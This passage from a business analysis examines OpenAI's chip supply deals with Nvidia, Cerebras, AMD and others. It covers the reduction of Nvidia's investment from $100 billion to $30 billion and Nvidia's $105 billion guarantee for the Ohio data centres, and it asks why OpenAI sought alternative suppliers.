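None of these figures is the share of OpenAI's inference that runs on fast chips. The first row leaves out most of the fleet, including the older Nvidia systems that OpenAI already used through Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The other two rows include training. OpenAI gave no date for the 3 gigawatts, while the Cerebras capacity is due in stages through 2028. OpenAI can also sell fast service on Nvidia's hardware, as it did with the Ultrafast tier of GPT-6 Astra, so Cerebras's share is not the share of all fast inference.

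One of the results comes close to the source's 10% if we count only capacity used for inference and guess how much goes to training. Of the Nvidia capacity announced in February, 60% was for inference. If the same share applied to all 30 gigawatts, OpenAI would have 18 gigawatts for inference, and Cerebras's 2 gigawatts would be 11% of that. Cerebras had issued OpenAI warrants tied to 2 gigawatts in December 2025, so someone familiar with that plan could have had roughly this share in mind. But the 30-gigawatt plan became known two months after the Reuters story, and nobody has published how OpenAI divides its computing between training and inference.

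Dividing Nvidia's 3 gigawatts for inference by the 30 planned for 2030 also gives 10%. Anyone who accepted Zuhair's guess could conclude that Groq-based hardware would supply 10% of OpenAI's computing, but that would be a share of all its computing, including training. There are so many capacity figures to compare that some of the ratios were bound to be close to 10%.

### From $100 billion to $30 billion

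When Reuters published the figure, OpenAI and Nvidia had been negotiating for more than four months. On 22 September 2025, they had announced a letter of intent, a document that sets out what two parties plan to agree. OpenAI (2025) gave the main terms:

- OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for training and inference
- Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt was deployed
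- the first gigawatt would come in the second half of 2026 and use Vera Rubin

This works out at $10 billion of investment per gigawatt. Nvidia later estimated that it could earn $600 billion from selling OpenAI 16 gigawatts, or about $37.5 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Nvidia would have invested about a quarter of its sales to OpenAI back in the company in exchange for shares, and OpenAI would have used the cash to buy GPUs.

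The companies said they expected to settle the details within weeks, but they had still not signed in December, when Fortune (2025) reported on comments by Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer. Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that there was "no assurance that any investment will be completed on expected terms, if at all." The warning also covered planned investments in Anthropic and Intel, so it is weak evidence of trouble with OpenAI in particular. The delay is better evidence. During that time, OpenAI made deals with AMD and others, and one of Reuters' sources said OpenAI's changing product plans had slowed the talks.

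On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Nvidia's $30 billion would buy about 3.6% of the company. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes this stake as the outcome of the $100 billion plan.

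The terms changed too. The letter of intent had tied Nvidia's money to the deployment of each gigawatt, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't. The announcement lists 5 gigawatts of new Nvidia capacity, 3 of them reserved for inference, whereas the letter had covered 10 gigawatts without dividing them between inference and training. OpenAI would hardly have made that commitment less than four weeks after the Reuters story if it planned to move its inference away from Nvidia. But gigawatts don't measure how fast each user gets answers, so the deal could have met OpenAI's need for cheap, high-volume inference without making Codex much faster.

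### The guarantee for the Ohio data centres

By the summer, Nvidia was discussing a different kind of support. OpenAI wanted to rent a huge group of data centres that SoftBank-owned SB Energy would build in southern Ohio, but it lacked the credit rating that lenders normally want for a project of this size. On 26 July, the Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion of the financing. The Next Web's *Nvidia in talks to backstop $250bn of OpenAI’s data-centre financing* noted that neither company had confirmed this. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% the next morning, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026).

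Nvidia signed a smaller version on 17 August, with a limit of $105 billion. OpenAI will lease the site for 20 years. Nvidia will be the only supplier of chips for the first 4.25 gigawatts and may extend the arrangement to another 3.75. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* (2026) describes what would happen if OpenAI got into trouble:

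1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
3. If it can't, it tries to sell the buildings.
4. Nvidia pays whatever shortfall remains, up to the limit.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia the amount that Nvidia paid.

For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed a building's value at $10 billion and SB Energy could recover only $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's promise to repay would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating.

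The Next Web's headline claim that Nvidia isn't backing the rent is too strong. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes support for "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a minimum value for the site. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) also reports that the guarantee covers conditional lease and power payments, based on Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator.

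The drop from $250 billion to $105 billion also mostly reflects a cut in the number of buildings Nvidia covered, not in the amount it guaranteed per gigawatt. The Journal's figure was for 10 gigawatts, or $25 billion per gigawatt, and the signed guarantee comes to $24.7 billion for each of the first 4.25 gigawatts. The comparison would be a little more favourable to Nvidia if the Journal's 10 gigawatts referred to the site's planned power plants, which are to supply about 8 gigawatts of computing.

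Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia uses its own finances to help a customer buy Nvidia's products. Nvidia rejects the term, saying that OpenAI will pay the rent. As long as OpenAI can pay, that is true, and no money goes from Nvidia to OpenAI under the guarantee. But the guarantee lets SB Energy borrow for buildings that only Nvidia's chips may fill, so Nvidia still takes on risk to secure its own sales. Rooprai and Bautzer's Reuters report, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, quotes Danni Hewson of the stockbroker AJ Bell, who thinks investors are right to worry but that some circularity was inevitable with so few companies involved.

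None of this will affect the speed of Codex much in the near term, because the first 800 megawatts in Ohio aren't expected to start running until 2028. But the site commits OpenAI to Nvidia's chips through several generations of hardware, in buildings where it won't be able to install Cerebras's systems, AMD's GPUs or its own Jalapeño chips.

Nvidia's figure of 12 gigawatts through 2030 is larger than the 10 in the letter of intent, and it would rise to about 16 if Nvidia extended the Ohio deal. The plan to buy Nvidia's hardware therefore grew, while the investment that was supposed to pay for part of it fell by 70%.

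Nvidia reported on 17 November that it had begun shipping Vera Rubin, the hardware named in the letter, and that its quarterly data centre revenue had reached $107.6 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Kress, by then interim chief executive, raised the growth forecast for the financial year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. These figures make it unlikely that OpenAI's search for other chips had damaged Nvidia's business by the end of 2026.

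### OpenAI's other suppliers

OpenAI buys from many companies besides Nvidia and Cerebras. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's finance chief lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, AMD, Broadcom, CoreWeave, Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank, and calls Microsoft's computing and Nvidia's chips "foundational" to the company's growth. Some of these firms make chips, while others mostly run or build data centres that may be full of Nvidia chips.

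AMD, the largest rival chip maker on the list, has agreed to supply 6 gigawatts of GPUs. In November, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X systems over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*).

Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI in February and signed a multiyear partnership with the company, but OpenAI's announcement of the round included no figure for Amazon's computing capacity.

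Google isn't on Friar's list. OpenAI may still rent some capacity from it, but Google was apparently not a major supplier in August 2026.

AMD's GPUs use external memory, as Nvidia's do, so the AMD agreement doesn't seem to address the complaint Reuters reported. The agreement covers eight times as much power as OpenAI's firm commitment to Cerebras. Most of OpenAI's purchases from other chip makers therefore probably have more to do with price and supply than with how fast each user gets answers.

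### Why did OpenAI look elsewhere?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI needed very fast answers for a small part of its work and bought hardware for that part. The 10% figure fits this well, since someone describing a complete change of supplier would have named a larger share. OpenAI's use of Cerebras also fits, since Cerebras ran a coding model and then a premium tier for selected customers. Friar describes a general policy of matching each kind of work to the system that suits it best, and mentions low-latency inference as one of the strengths that suppliers bring. The main difficulty with this explanation is that OpenAI later ran Ultrafast on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI did need the speed, but by October 2026 it no longer needed a supplier other than Nvidia to get it, at least up to the speeds it was selling.

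OpenAI may also have wanted a stronger position in its talks with Nvidia. The complaints became public while the two companies were negotiating a very large investment. Friar writes that having a choice of suppliers helps OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline as market conditions change." She was writing about all of OpenAI's suppliers, six months after the Reuters story, so her article shows that OpenAI values this leverage but not whether it was the reason for the search.

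Some evidence counts against a bluff. OpenAI committed to spending more than $20 billion with Cerebras, which is a lot if the only aim was to threaten Nvidia. If OpenAI wanted a larger investment from Nvidia, it failed, although it may have preferred $30 billion with fewer conditions. Lower chip prices would be a more natural goal, but the companies haven't published what OpenAI pays. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026. Broad price cuts would normally have lowered that margin, but a discount for one customer might not have changed it noticeably.

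OpenAI understandably needed leverage, and Nvidia had reasons to listen. Nvidia hopes to earn $600 billion from OpenAI. Spread evenly from late 2026 to the end of 2030, that would be about $35 billion a quarter, or a third of Nvidia's current data centre revenue. OpenAI's technical need for other chips also strengthens its bargaining position, because a supplier takes a threat to leave more seriously when the customer has a real use for the alternative.

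The boldest interpretation is that OpenAI had begun to move away from Nvidia. That depends on whether one measures Nvidia's share or the amount OpenAI buys. In February, OpenAI said that Nvidia powered the vast majority of its inference fleet. Twelve gigawatts would be 40% of the 30 that OpenAI planned for 2030, and 16 would be 53%. If those plans hold, Nvidia's share will fall from nearly all to about half.

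The comparison is rough because the February statement covered only inference, while the plans also cover training. The two gigawatt figures also come from different months and may not count power in the same way. Nvidia's share looks larger when measured in dollars. The $600 billion for 16 gigawatts would be 70% of the $856 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. But the $600 billion is not all OpenAI's own spending, because cloud companies and other partners buy many of the chips that OpenAI uses.

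The amount of Nvidia hardware, however, is set to rise steeply. That growth is the best argument for those who doubt a break between the companies, since moving 10% of inference elsewhere would leave 90%. If Nvidia supplied all of a 2-gigawatt inference fleet and later 90% of a 10-gigawatt one, its share would fall by a tenth, but its hardware in use would grow from 2 gigawatts to 9.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, Nvidia won't supply all of the other 90%, because some of that work will go to AMD and to OpenAI's own chips. Second, the 10% could bring in much more than a tenth of the revenue. If OpenAI sold 10% of its tokens at twice the standard price, which is what it charges for Fast mode, those tokens would bring in 18% of the revenue. At six times the standard price, which Anthropic charged for its first fast mode, they would bring in 40%. That would help explain why Nvidia agreed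 to a $20 billion deal for Groq's technology even though the work involved was apparently such a small part of what its largest customers do.

OpenAI's Cerebras contract is best explained by a technical need, since the companies said its purpose was faster responses and OpenAI used the first systems for that. The much larger AMD agreement and the Jalapeño project are better evidence that OpenAI wanted to depend less on Nvidia. Both began before Reuters reported any complaint about speed, and OpenAI would have had good reasons for them even if Codex had been fast enough.
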